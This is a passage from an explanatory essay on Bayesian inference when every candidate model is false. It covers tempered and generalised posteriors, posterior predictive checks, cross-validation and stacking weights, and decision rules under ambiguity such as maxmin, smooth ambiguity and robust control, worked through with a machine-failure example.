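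Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tries a range of learning rates. For each rate, it goes through the data in order, updating the tempered posterior and forecasting the next observation with a parameter value drawn from it. It then selects the rate with the lowest expected total loss. Scoring single draws, rather than the averaged forecast, removes the advantage that the mixture gained from the easy points. In one example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4. It did far better than the standard method in the regressions with easy points and nearly as well in those without. Estimating the learning rate by maximising the marginal likelihood, as an ordinary Bayesian might, failed badly.

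The existing theoretical guarantee for SafeBayes assumes that no observation can favour one candidate over another by more than a fixed factor, and it applies to an average of all the posteriors computed as the data come in. A fixed learning rate only postpones the fair-coin problem. With w = 0.1, the posterior after 100,000 tosses is as polarised as the standard posterior after 1,000. If one of the models is true, tempering with w = 0.1 also makes each step of the log odds ten times smaller, so finding that model takes ten times as many observations.

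### Replacing the log score

Tempering still targets the closest model in KL divergence, which may be the wrong target. The log score has no lower limit, so a few very improbable observations can dominate the fit. Suppose nine readings are close to 0 and one is 50. A normal model with a standard deviation of 1 and a flat prior puts the mean at 5, give or take 0.3, which is far from every reading. The traditional Bayesian remedy is a model with heavier tails, which makes a reading of 50 less improbable.

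*Generalised Bayes* changes the score instead. Jewson explains it through a result by Bissiri and colleagues, which describes the ordinary posterior as the distribution q over parameter values that minimises

E_q[ −ln P(data | θ) ] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The expression balances fit to the data against distance from the prior, and it does not require the model to be true. Replacing −ln P(data | θ) with another loss ℓ(data, θ) gives a posterior proportional to the prior times e^(−ℓ). A loss that stops growing for distant points would keep the estimate in the example near 0. Other losses count classification errors, or compare the real data with simulations from the model. Many of these losses still lead to the right parameters if the model is true, but they need more data.

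A loss has no natural scale, however. Doubling it leaves the best-fitting value unchanged but narrows the posterior as if there were twice as much data. The analyst therefore has to calibrate the scale, usually with another learning rate. Different losses also lead to different parameter values when the model is false, so the analyst has to decide which kinds of error matter.

### Correcting the error bars

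Sometimes the target is acceptable and only the width of the posterior is wrong. Under standard conditions, the posterior in large samples is approximately normal around the closest parameter value, with a variance set by the curvature of the log likelihood. If the model is false, this variance generally differs from the estimate's variance across data sets, which the *sandwich* formula gives. The formula takes a matrix that measures how much the slope of the log likelihood varies and multiplies it on both sides by the inverse of the curvature matrix. If the model is correct, the result reduces to the ordinary variance.

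On the sticky machine, failures cluster, so 10,000 runs contain less information about the long-run rate than model B implies. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0024, rather than the 0.0014 implied by B, so B's 95% interval contains the true rate of 0.0196 only about 75% of the time. A learning rate of 0.34 would correct the interval's coverage. With several parameters, a single learning rate generally cannot correct every interval, so some methods adjust the curvature of the log likelihood instead.

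The corrected interval still covers only the long-run failure rate, so the owner cannot learn from it that the true probability of failure is 0.5 on the run after a failure. Jewson notes that a better model would remove many of these problems, though even very complex models can be misspecified. Stacking changes how the models are combined by choosing weights for predictive performance, and it need not settle on a single model.

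### Models nobody has thought of

Gelman and Shalizi object to the alternative of adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, "none of the above", with its own prior probability. They argue that nobody can calculate the likelihood of the data under such a hypothesis, and that including it would generally change the posterior more than slightly.

The effect can be large, even with the owner's original ten successes. Suppose the catch-all has a prior probability of 0.1 and A and B split the rest equally. Its posterior probability is then 0 if the unknown process made ten successes impossible, and 0.18 if it made them certain. The owner also needs the catch-all's forecast for the next run, which could be anything. For example, a machine that never fails and one with a part that always lasts exactly ten runs would both produce ten successes, but the second would fail on the next run. Depending on that forecast,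 the overall probability of failure is between 0.014 and 0.196, and the largest loss at which running is worthwhile is between 4 and 72. The ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same, but it is no longer enough to determine the decision.

Gelman and Shalizi prefer to leave the unknown models out of the calculation and look for evidence that the known ones are failing. When two models are plausible, they would rather build a larger one that contains both than give one a probability of 40% and the other 60%. For example, political scientists have compared a theory in which people vote for the party nearest to their views with one in which they prefer a party that takes a stronger position on the same side. Gelman and Shalizi would fit a model in which voters do some of each.

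### Checking a model without an alternative

Their main tool is the *posterior predictive check*. The analyst

1. draws a parameter value from the posterior;
2. simulates a data set of the same size as the real one;
3. computes some summary of the simulated data;
4. repeats this many times and compares the results with the same summary of the real data.

A *Bayesian p-value* is the share of simulations whose summary is at least as extreme as that of the real data. Gelman and Shalizi usually prefer graphs, because a graph can also suggest what is wrong with the model.

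Whether a check exposes a fault depends on which summary of the data it uses. For 10,000 runs of the sticky machine, the total number of failures would look normal, because model B's failure rate has been adjusted to match it. But model B predicts that about 4 failures will immediately follow another failure, while the machine produces about 98. A passed check counts in a model's favour only if it had a good chance of exposing a fault, a requirement that Gelman and Shalizi take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo.

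A check can also catch the overconfident coin models. With 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds favour the 0.6 model over the 0.4 model by 11 million to 1. But the 0.6 model predicts about 600 heads with a standard deviation of 15, so 520 is more than five standard deviations too low. *Analogy between (a) model checking in Bayesian statistics, and (b) the self-correcting* (2024), a blog post, argues that methods should fail loudly rather than quietly, because a ridiculous answer alerts people to a problem in the model. A posterior probability of 0.9999 for a reasonable-looking tree is a quiet failure, so a deliberate check matters more. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* found slight mismatches between simulated horsefly trees and those inferred from the data, a sign that the prior on trees was misspecified. The parameter estimates had nevertheless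 passed a separate calibration test.

Gelman and Shalizi's examples come from political science. They first modelled American voting with a separate baseline for each state but the same effect of income everywhere. Graphs of the survey data showed that this model did not fit. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that the voting gap between rich and poor is much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the posterior probability of either model.

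They argue from such cases that model checking is not part of Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule can only move probability among the models on the list, while a check can reject all of them before anyone has a replacement. They compare this with physics around 1900, when anomalies had already revealed problems with Newtonian theory before relativity and quantum mechanics existed.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that checks are essential but wants them to end in Bayesian estimation. He fitted a straight line to 50 artificial data points that followed a curve, with a few outliers. To test for curvature, he compared the two points at the ends with the two in the middle. The Bayesian p-value was 0.116, too large to reject the line. He then added a curvature term, allowed for outliers, and estimated the curvature at 0.23, with a 95% interval from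 0.20 to 0.26. Kruschke concludes that p-values are too ambiguous to rely on, because an analyst can keep trying summaries until one gives the desired answer.

The example somewhat favors his side, because his summary used only four of the 50 points and his larger model had the same form as the process that generated the data. Still, he is right that the larger model gives a clearer answer once someone has thought of it. He also suggests that noticing a pattern in a graph may be a kind of Bayesian inference by the brain. That could be true, but the statistician cannot write down the prior, so the step remains outside the formal calculation. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, likewise accept the criticism of Bayesian statistics done without model checking, but they approach checking from within the Bayesian framework.

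In practice, both sides would treat the sticky machine much the same way. They would notice that the failures cluster, add a separate failure probability for runs that follow a failure, and use Bayes' rule to estimate it at about 0.5, give or take 0.04. They disagree about whether noticing the clusters is part of Bayesian inference. Neither side could have noticed them after the first ten runs, which contained no failures.

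## Is it better to weight models by how well they predict new data?

A model's posterior probability is the probability that it produced the data, which is hard to interpret when every candidate is false. Forecasters can ask instead which model, or which combination of models, will best predict new data. Their target is the *expected log predictive density* (elpd), the total log score that a fitted model M would get on average on n new observations from the true process:

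elpd(M) = n × E[ ln P(ỹ | D, M) ]

Here ỹ is a new observation, D is the data used to fit the model, and E is the average over the true distribution of ỹ. Nobody knows that distribution, so analysts must estimate the elpd from the data they have. Scoring a model on the same data used to fit it would make flexible models look better at prediction than they are.

### Leaving one observation out

*Leave-one-out cross-validation* (LOO) removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, and records the log of the probability that the fitted model gives to the missing observation. It does this for every observation and adds up the results:

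elpd_loo(M) = Σ ln P(yᵢ | all data except yᵢ, M)

For the machine's ten successes, model A scores 10 × ln 0.99 ≈ −0.10. Model B, fitted to nine successes, gives the missing one a probability of 10/11, so it scores −0.95. The gap is 0.85 nats, compared with 2.3 nats between the log marginal likelihoods. The marginal likelihood includes B's poor forecasts from the first few runs, while every LOO forecast uses nine runs. (A compromise called the conditional marginal likelihood leaves out only the earliest forecasts.)

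LOO is therefore less sensitive to the prior than the marginal likelihood is. Limiting B's failure rate to between 0 and 0.2 multiplies its marginal likelihood by 4.6 but the product of its LOO probabilities by only 1.3. After a hundred successes, the two versions of B have almost the same LOO score, while their marginal likelihoods still differ by a factor of five.

Hirotugu Akaike proposed a cheaper estimate of the same target in the 1970s. In large samples, a model with d parameters fits its own data about d/2 nats better than the ideal parameter values would, and predicts an equally large new data set about d/2 nats worse. Akaike therefore subtracted d from the best log likelihood. Multiplying the result by −2 gives the *Akaike information criterion*:

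AIC = −2 ln P(D | θ̂, M) + 2d

For a coin with seven heads in ten tosses and an unknown θ, Akaike's estimate of the elpd is −7.11, and LOO with a uniform prior gives −7.06. The fair-coin model scores −6.93, so both methods slightly favour it. BIC has a similar formula to AIC, but it approximates the marginal likelihood and subtracts (ln n)/2 nats per parameter, where AIC subtracts 1.

LOO needs a separate fit for every observation, which can take too long. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) describes a shortcut that needs only one fit. It draws values of θ from the full posterior and weights each draw by 1/P(yᵢ | θ), which cancels the influence of observation i. A few draws can get very large weights if they make that observation very improbable. *Pareto smoothed importance sampling* (PSIS) replaces the largest weights with values from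 a smooth curve fitted to them. The curve's shape parameter, k̂, measures how extreme the weights are.

Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, ran the PSIS shortcut and its alternatives 100 times each on up to 37 combinations of model and data set. They conclude that PSIS is trustworthy only if k̂ is below 0.7 for every observation. Even refitting the model each time can fail, because each fit uses a finite number of random draws. In two cases where a few observations lay far outside the model's predictions, refitting underestimated the elpd by 17 and 78 nats. An error of 5 nats would change the odds between two models by a factor of about 150. Their new diagnostic, which estimates the error of the total score, rejected every run in the cases where refitting was badly wrong.

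### Turning scores into weights

*Pseudo-BMA* gives each model a weight proportional to exp(elpd_loo), so the LOO score replaces the log marginal likelihood. For the machine, A gets 0.70 and B gets 0.30, compared with posterior probabilities of 0.909 and 0.091. *Akaike weights* use exp(−AIC/2) in the same way. *Pseudo-BMA+* allows for the limited amount of data by randomly weighting the observations, recalculating the model weights, and averaging the results over many repetitions. This moves the model weights away from 0 and 1.

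*Stacking* scores the combined forecast instead of each model separately. David Wolpert proposed it in 1992, and early work mostly combined single-number forecasts. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions. They choose the weights w₁, w₂, … that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ ln [ Σₖ wₖ P(yᵢ | all data except yᵢ, Mₖ) ]

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. Because the sum over models is inside the logarithm, a model gets weight for predicting observations that the others predict badly. A mediocre model can get a large weight if it complements the best one, and a good model can get none if it duplicates another.

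Suppose a coin lands heads 510 times in 1,000 tosses, and the two false models give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The posterior odds in favour of the 0.6 model are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Stacking, by contrast, puts a weight w on the 0.6 model and gives heads a probability of 0.4 + 0.2w. Neither model has a parameter to fit, so leaving out a toss doesn't change either model's forecast. The log score is therefore highest when the combined forecast equals the observed share of heads, 0.51, which gives w = 0.55.

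| Method | Weight on the 0.6 model | Forecast for heads | Loss per toss if the coin is fair (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging, pseudo-BMA | 0.9997 | 0.600 | 0.0204 |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | 0.73 | 0.547 | 0.0044 |
| Stacking | 0.55 | 0.510 | 0.0002 |

With 490 heads instead, Bayesian averaging would give the 0.4 model a weight of 0.9997 and forecast 0.400. The stacked forecast would move only from 0.51 to 0.49. Stacking avoids the fair-coin paradox because it can keep both models when they are equally wrong.

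However, a stacked forecast always lies between the forecasts of its members. If the machine's failures come in clusters, no weights on models A and B can produce the true failure probability of 0.5 after a failure.

### How stacking performs

Yao and colleagues first drew data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. Their eight candidate models had the same standard deviation and integer means from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, Bayesian averaging comes to put all its weight on the model with mean 3, whose forecasts lose 0.08 nats per observation relative to the true distribution. A mixture of 60% mean 3 and 40% mean 4 loses only about 0.01. Over 500 repetitions, stacking had the best log score except in extremely small samples.

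They then fixed the sample size at 15 and added copies of the model with mean 4. With each added copy, Bayesian averaging gave that mean more total weight and made worse forecasts. The copies did not affect stacking. A Bayesian can avoid this by dividing the prior probability among similar models, but must first notice that they are similar.

In another simulation, 15 predictors together explained 80% of the variance in an outcome. When each candidate model contained just one predictor, so every model was false, stacking predicted best, even in small samples. Bayesian averaging predicted better than selecting a single model, but this advantage disappeared as the sample grew.

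They also compared 15 nested models, which used the first predictor, the first two, and so on. The largest model was true, so the problem was M-closed and should have suited Bayesian averaging. In the larger samples, most other methods put nearly all their weight on the true model, but Bayesian averaging did not. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the very wide priors on the coefficients. The result is therefore evidence against averaging with careless priors, and Bayesian averaging would probably have done better with better ones.

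Stacking does not always predict better than Bayesian averaging. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) compared the two on models that were programs written by a language model, and found that stacking spread the weight over more models but predicted no better.

### Small samples

After ten tosses of a fair coin, stacking gives all the weight to one of the two coin models unless exactly five tosses land heads, which happens a quarter of the time. Its forecasts lose 0.015 nats per toss on average, three times as much as Bayesian averaging. After 1,000 tosses, stacking loses only 0.0005 nats per toss, compared with 0.018 for Bayesian averaging.

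In *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, Vassend (2026) found a similar pattern with regressions that each used a few randomly chosen predictors. Akaike-style weights, based on cross-validation, predicted much better than stacking in very small samples and worse in large ones. Stacking had a better log score than Akaike-style weights on eight of twelve real data sets, including the largest (30,161 observations), but a worse score on the two smallest (65 and 99 observations).

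Vassend's method combines the two ideas. It scores the combined forecast, as stacking does, but penalises weights that differ from a starting set, which favours the models that overfit least. It had the best score on nine of the twelve data sets, and in simulations its weights varied less between samples. The results are promising, but they come from one paper, and the average gain over stacking was only 0.004 nats per observation.

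### Finding the true model

LOO is a poor way to establish that a simple law is true. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) recounts Jun Shao's 1993 proof that, when nested linear models include the true one, the probability that LOO with squared errors selects it does not approach 1 as data accumulate. With unlimited data, every model that contains the truth predicts equally well, so noise in the LOO estimate can lead LOO to select a model that is too large. AIC has the same problem. In a large sample from a fair coin, it selects the model with an unknown θ about 16% of the time, and more tosses don't reduce that rate. For BIC, the chance is about 0.9% at 1,000 tosses and keeps falling with more tosses.

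In 2018, Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers criticised LOO because its support for a simple law stays limited no matter how much data fit the law perfectly. If exactly half of all tosses land heads, the fair-coin model's LOO score is never more than 1 nat above that of the model with a uniform prior on θ, so its pseudo-BMA weight never exceeds 0.73. The Bayes factor in its favour grows from 25 after 1,000 tosses to about 800 after a million.

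Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, reply that this property is "known and essentially unimportant". They are right about prediction, because both models' forecasts become almost identical. But the Bayes factor is much more informative about whether the coin is exactly fair.

### What the weights mean

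Stacking weights are not degrees of belief. Suppose the 0.6 coin model is true. In about half of all data sets, the share of heads falls below 0.6 and stacking gives some weight to the false model. In those cases the weight averages about 0.06 after 1,000 tosses, although the posterior odds against the false model are typically around 10³⁵ to 1. A weight of 0.06 barely affects the forecast, but it is far too large to be the probability that the false model is true.

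Yao and colleagues combined eight models of whether 3,020 households in Bangladesh would stop using wells contaminated with arsenic. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible model and 0.09 to a simple one that the flexible model contained as a special case. For households very close to a safe well, the flexible model predicted that they would be less likely to switch as the distance to it increased. Yao and colleagues treat this predicted drop as a flaw, because such flexible curves tend to fluctuate at the edges of the data. Adding some of the simple model made the drop slightly less steep. Vassend interprets such weights as relative trust in the models' predictions.

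Leaving out single observations also assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In a machine with sticky failures, a run between two failures probably failed too, so LOO lets a model use the later run to "predict" the earlier one, which the owner cannot do. For data collected over time, Presicce and Banerjee (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation*, choose stacking weights by scoring forecasts one step ahead. Similarly, when data are grouped by patient, an analyst who wants to test how well a model will predict a new patient should leave out all of one patient's measurements together.

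### Keeping the largest model

For the coin, a single model that allows every θ between 0.4 and 0.6 would make weights unnecessary. Riha and colleagues ask how often the same is true of nested models in general. In their single-predictor simulation, stacking and selection by LOO scored worse than the larger model over some range of effect sizes, as did Bayesian averaging and selection by Bayes factor. Most of these methods still stayed within 4 nats of the best achievable score, and Riha and colleagues treat scores that close as practically indistinguishable.

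Riha and colleagues argue that the prior may cause the overfitting that people often try to avoid by selecting smaller models. Suppose a regression has p standardised, uncorrelated predictors, a noise variance of 1, and an independent normal prior with standard deviation 1 on each coefficient. Each predictor then adds an expected 1 to the variance of the outcome, so the prior implies that the predictors together explain about p/(p + 1) of that variance. That is 83% for 5 predictors and 97% for 30. With many predictors, priors that look harmless individually therefore imply almost perfect prediction before anyone has seen data.

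A *predictively consistent* prior prevents this. As the analyst adds components, the prior variance of the model's noise-free prediction must stay below a fixed limit and approach a stable value. The *R2D2 prior* meets this requirement by having the analyst set a prior on R², the share of variance that the predictors explain, and then dividing the explained variance among the coefficients. In the experiments, the prior mean of R² was 1/3 regardless of the number of predictors.

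In one experiment, Riha and colleagues used data sets of 100 observations in which 30 correlated predictors together explained half the variance. As they added predictors, the models with independent priors eventually predicted worse, while models with the R2D2 prior could include all 30 without predicting worse. Logistic regressions gave similar results.

In a harder test, only 15 of 50 predictors mattered, and a program added predictors one at a time according to their LOO scores. Stopping early sometimes helped when the models used independent priors, but keeping all 50 predictors was safe with the R2D2 prior. With five or more predictors, the R2D2 models always predicted better than those with independent priors.

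These experiments make a good case for thinking about priors jointly, but independent priors of fixed width are a weak baseline. Riha and colleagues did not test normal priors that narrow as predictors are added, which would also limit the variance. They also concentrated on additive models with at least as many observations as predictors.

Selection can still help when an effect is very weak and data are scarce, because estimating the effect may add more error than ignoring it. Cost and ease of explanation are also good reasons to use a simpler model.

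A prior that suits prediction can also be bad for estimating causal effects. Riha and colleagues simulated trials with 150 participants, one treatment and 100 other variables. In the setting with the weakest signal, a single R2D2 prior over all the coefficients shrank the estimated treatment effect so much that 90% intervals contained the true effect only 12% of the time. Giving the treatment its own normal prior raised this to 90%, and the intervals were about 5% shorter than those from a model containing only the treatment.

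### Choosing a method

For prediction with nested models, the best starting point is usually the largest model with a carefully chosen joint prior. Stacking is more useful for models that are hard to merge, such as rival simulations built by different teams, if there are plenty of exchangeable data. With few data, Bayesian averaging or pseudo-BMA+ is safer. Bayes factors are better for testing whether a particular law holds, if one of the candidates could be true and the analyst can defend the priors.

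Stacking is still an unsafe basis for decisions about rare failures. Model A gave each of the machine's ten successes, when held out, a higher probability than model B did, so stacking puts all the weight on A. The owner would then run the machine for losses up to L = 99, compared with 59 under Bayesian averaging and about 30 under pseudo-BMA. A single failure on the next run would cut A's stacking weight from 1 to 0.55 and the limit from 99 to 12. Model B matters to the owner because it may help predict future failures, and scores on past successes cannot show how much it would help.

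## Should a decision maker average over models or guard against the worst one?

An owner who averages models A and B will run the machine for losses up to about L = 59. That limit depends on giving each model a prior probability of 1/2, and an owner who cannot defend that number may prefer a rule that guards against the less favourable model. Much of the interest in such rules goes back to *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), which used bets on coloured balls to challenge expected utility.

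### Ellsberg's urns

One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn has a named colour. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) recount in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* that people tend not to care which colour they bet on, but prefer either bet on the known urn to either bet on the unknown one.

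No probabilities fit these choices. Someone who would rather bet on red in the known urn than in the unknown one must give red a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they must give black a probability below 1/2 too, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to both, so Savage's sure-thing principle requires anyone who prefers red to black to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" as well.

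Uncertainty about which probabilities are right is usually called *ambiguity*. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people deliberately depart from Savage's axioms when a situation is highly ambiguous. Savage himself did so when tested in 1958, and stood by his choices. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms.

The best argument that the usual preferences in the three-colour urn are mistaken comes from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who felt guilty about his own choices. In his argument, a fair coin decides which bet a person with these preferences gets. Under plan 1, they get the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. Under plan 2, they get the bet on black if it lands heads and the bet on "red or yellow" if it lands tails. They prefer the plan 1 bet whichever way the coin lands, so it seems they should prefer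 plan 1. But both plans win with probability 1/2 whatever colour is drawn from the urn.

The argument assumes that a preference for each part of a mixture carries over to the whole, an assumption called the *independence axiom*. Someone who dislikes ambiguity can reply that the two bets in plan 2 hedge each other, because one wins exactly when the other loses. The plan therefore has known odds even though neither bet does. Raiffa can answer that the hedge disappears once the coin has landed. They disagree about whether to judge the plan before or after the toss. The same question arises whenever a cautious person learns something between two decisions.

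Ellsberg observed that many people do not expect the worst but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. His rule scores an action by

ρ × (expected utility under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility under any plausible estimate)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures confidence in the best estimate. If the machine's owner uses the averaged forecast as the best estimate and sets ρ to 1/2, the limit on L falls from 59 to 19.

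### Maxmin

With ρ = 0, only the lowest expected utility counts. This is the *maxmin* rule, which scores an action f by

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where C is a set of probability distributions and E_P is the average under P. Abraham Wald proposed the rule in 1950 for statistical problems in which the prior does not exist or is unknown.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the maxmin rule from conditions on preferences. They replaced the independence axiom with *certainty-independence*, which says that if someone prefers f to g, mixing each with the same sure outcome in the same proportions must not reverse the preference. A sure outcome cannot hedge anything, so this condition is compatible with the reply to Raiffa. A second condition, *uncertainty aversion*, allows a preference for hedging by requiring that someone who is indifferent between f and g like a mixture of them at least as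 much as either. Together with standard requirements such as transitivity, these conditions hold exactly when the person follows the maxmin rule for some utility function and some set C. If the person thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the known urn.

Running the machine is worth 0.99 − 0.01L under model A and (11 − L)/12 under model B. The value under B is always lower, so a maxmin owner acts as if B were certainly true and runs the machine only up to L = 11. Model A's posterior probability of 0.909 does not affect this decision, but the data still do, through B's forecast. After a hundred successes, the two models' forecasts would nearly agree, and the maxmin limit would rise to 99.

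### Minimax regret

Savage suggested a less pessimistic rule in 1951. The *regret* of an action under a model is the amount by which it falls short of the best action under that model:

regret(f, M) = [highest expected utility of any action under M] − E_M[u(f)]

The owner chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. At L = 15, running the machine has no regret under A and a regret of 0.33 under B, while leaving it off has a regret of 0.84 under A and none under B. The owner therefore runs the machine, although a maxmin owner would not. The two largest regrets are equal at L ≈ 20.4, so under this rule the owner runs the machine only when L is below that value.

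For two actions and two models that disagree about which action is better, minimax regret gives the same choice as averaging over the models with weights of 1/2. The owner would then be using the prior weights, as if the ten runs had provided no evidence about which model is better.

Minimax regret satisfies a version of the independence axiom, but an option that nobody takes can change the choice among the others. Suppose that at L = 15 the owner can also take a side bet instead of running the machine, worth +1 if B is true and −10 if A is true. The best result under B is now 1, so the regret of running under B rises from 0.33 to 1.33, while the largest regret of leaving the machine off rises only to 1. The owner rejects the bet, whose largest regret is 10.84, but also stops running the machine. This change is hard to defend when the owner never intended to bet.

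### Smooth ambiguity

Maxmin and minimax regret ignore the posterior probabilities of the models. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep them and add a curved function φ:

V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ]

The inner average is the expected utility of the action f under one model π. The outer average is taken over the models, weighted by their probabilities μ. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary averaging. If φ bends downwards, a loss in expected utility under one model lowers the score by more than an equal gain under an equally probable model raises it.

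Suppose someone thinks the unknown urn is either all red or all black, with equal probability, and gives the prize a utility of 1. With the square root as φ, a bet on the known urn scores √0.5 ≈ 0.71. A bet on either color in the unknown urn scores the average of √1 and √0, which is 0.5. The person therefore makes Ellsberg's choices while holding ordinary probabilities over the contents of the unknown urn.

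Klibanoff and colleagues regard the separation of beliefs from attitudes as a key feature of their model. Two owners can agree about the probabilities of A and B and differ only in φ. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (2022), Denti and Pomatto derive the rule from preferences over acts. Their main axiom jointly weakens Savage's sure-thing principle and the independence axiom. They also study a decision maker who believes that enough data would reveal the true model.

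A common choice is φ(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity. At L = 50, running the machine is worth 0.49 under A and −3.25 under B, and the plain average is +0.15. To find the sure amount that the owner would consider equally good, apply φ, average, and undo φ:

−(1/α) ln[ 0.909 e^(−0.49α) + 0.091 e^(3.25α) ]

This is just above zero (+0.006) for α = 0.2, so the owner runs the machine, but it is −0.09 for α = 0.3, so the owner refuses. The decision changes at about α = 0.21. As α grows, the limit on L falls from 59, its value under averaging, towards 11, its value under maxmin. It is 32 for α = 1 and 14 for α = 10.

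### Distrusting a single model

Someone who has only one model can still doubt it. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took a method for handling this doubt from engineers, who design controllers that must work even when the model of the system is slightly wrong. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004), they and their colleagues describe a decision maker who fears that the data come from a perturbed version of the model, and they use KL divergence to limit how far that version can be from the original.

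Their *multiplier rule* imagines an opponent who replaces the model q with a worse distribution p, but must pay λ units of utility for each nat of divergence:

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ KL(p ‖ q) } = −λ ln E_q[ e^(−u(f)/λ) ]

A small λ puts only a small penalty on the opponent for choosing a bad distribution, so it represents a strong fear of misspecification. With an infinite λ, the opponent cannot depart from q, and the rule reduces to expected utility under q.

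Suppose the owner has only model A and L = 50. Expected utility is +0.49. With λ = 50, the worst distribution has a failure probability of 0.027 instead of 0.01, which lowers expected utility to −0.39. Adding the opponent's penalty of 0.51 gives a score of +0.12, so the owner runs the machine. With λ = 20, the worst-case failure probability rises to 0.115 and the score falls to −1.23, so the owner refuses. The decision changes at λ ≈ 41.

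The size of the stakes also matters. If a successful run earns 2 and a failure costs 100, an owner with λ = 50 refuses the gamble, but the same owner accepts it when both amounts are halved. Certainty-independence rules out this reversal, because halving the stakes is the same as mixing the gamble equally with a sure outcome of zero. The multiplier rule satisfies only *weak certainty-independence*, under which the ranking of two mixtures must not change when the sure outcome in both is replaced with another, but may change when the proportions do. The weaker condition seems appropriate here, because it is sensible to trust a model with small sums but not with large ones.

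### Distrusting every model on the list

An owner with two models has two separate worries. B may be right and A wrong, or both may be wrong, as they would be for a machine whose failures come in clusters. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* similarly distinguishes ambiguity about a prior over a family of models from misspecification of the models themselves.

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, put both worries into one rule. They call the models with a scientific motivation *structured* and collect them in a set Q. All other distributions are *unstructured* and serve only to test how badly a decision could turn out if every structured model is false. The rule scores an action by

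V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

where c(p, q) is a penalty that grows as p moves away from q. The opponent pays according to the distance from the *nearest* structured model. If the penalty is λ KL(p ‖ q), one can exchange the two minimisations and get

V(f) = min over q in Q of −λ ln E_q[ e^(−u(f)/λ) ]

So the owner works out the multiplier score under each model and takes the lowest. A larger Q represents more doubt about which model is right, and a smaller λ represents more fear that none is. The rule reduces to the multiplier rule when Q contains one model, and to maxmin when λ is infinite. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore interpret maxmin as the rule of someone who is averse to ambiguity but does not fear misspecification.

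Their derivation uses two rankings of the actions. In the first, f beats g only if it has the higher score under every structured model. This often leaves two actions unranked. At L = 30 and λ = 50, for example, running the machine has a positive score under A and a negative one under B. The second ranking determines the actual choice, so it has to compare every pair of actions. An axiom called *consistency* requires it to follow the first ranking wherever the first ranks two actions. Another, called *caution*, requires it to favour a sure outcome unless the first ranking favours the uncertain one. Leaving the machine off is a sure outcome, so at L = 30 it stays off. They also prove that strengthening weak certainty-independence to certainty-independence would remove the fear of misspecification and leave maxmin.

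Dropping the caution axiom allows less extreme rules, such as averaging the multiplier scores, weighted by each model's probability. With λ = 50 and the owner's posterior probabilities, this rule permits running up to about L = 39. All the structured models may be false, so Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues interpret a model's probability as the belief that it is the closest to the truth. Adding a curved φ gives a version of smooth ambiguity that also allows for misspecification.

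| Rule | Models used | Largest L at which the owner runs the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A and B | 59 |
| Multiplier, λ = 50 | A only | 54 |
| Smooth ambiguity, α = 0.3 | A and B | 47 |
| Multiplier, λ = 20 | A only | 35 |
| Minimax regret | A and B | 20 |
| Maxmin | A and B | 11 |
| 2025 criterion, λ = 50 | A and B | 9.9 |
| 2025 criterion, λ = 20 | A and B | 8.6 |

Any of these owners would run the machine at L = 8 and leave it off at L = 60, so the choice of rule matters only for values of L in between.

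Fear of misspecification can make a decision maker too cautious in cases where the model's advice is sound, as the machine with clustered failures shows. At L = 40, an owner who trusts model B after 10,000 runs makes the serious mistake of running the machine straight after a failure. An owner who uses B with λ = 50 correctly leaves it off after a failure, but also leaves it off after every success, when running is worth +0.59. The rule allows for B being wrong without using any information about where it is wrong. A check that exposed the clusters would be worth far more than a well-chosen λ.

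### Changing plans and avoiding information

Suppose a maxmin chooser who cares only about expected dollars faces the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. A bet that pays $100 on "black or yellow" has an expected value of $66.67 however many of the 60 are black. The same bet on "red or yellow" has an expected value of only $33.33 in the worst case, when no ball is yellow. The chooser therefore plans to take "black or yellow".

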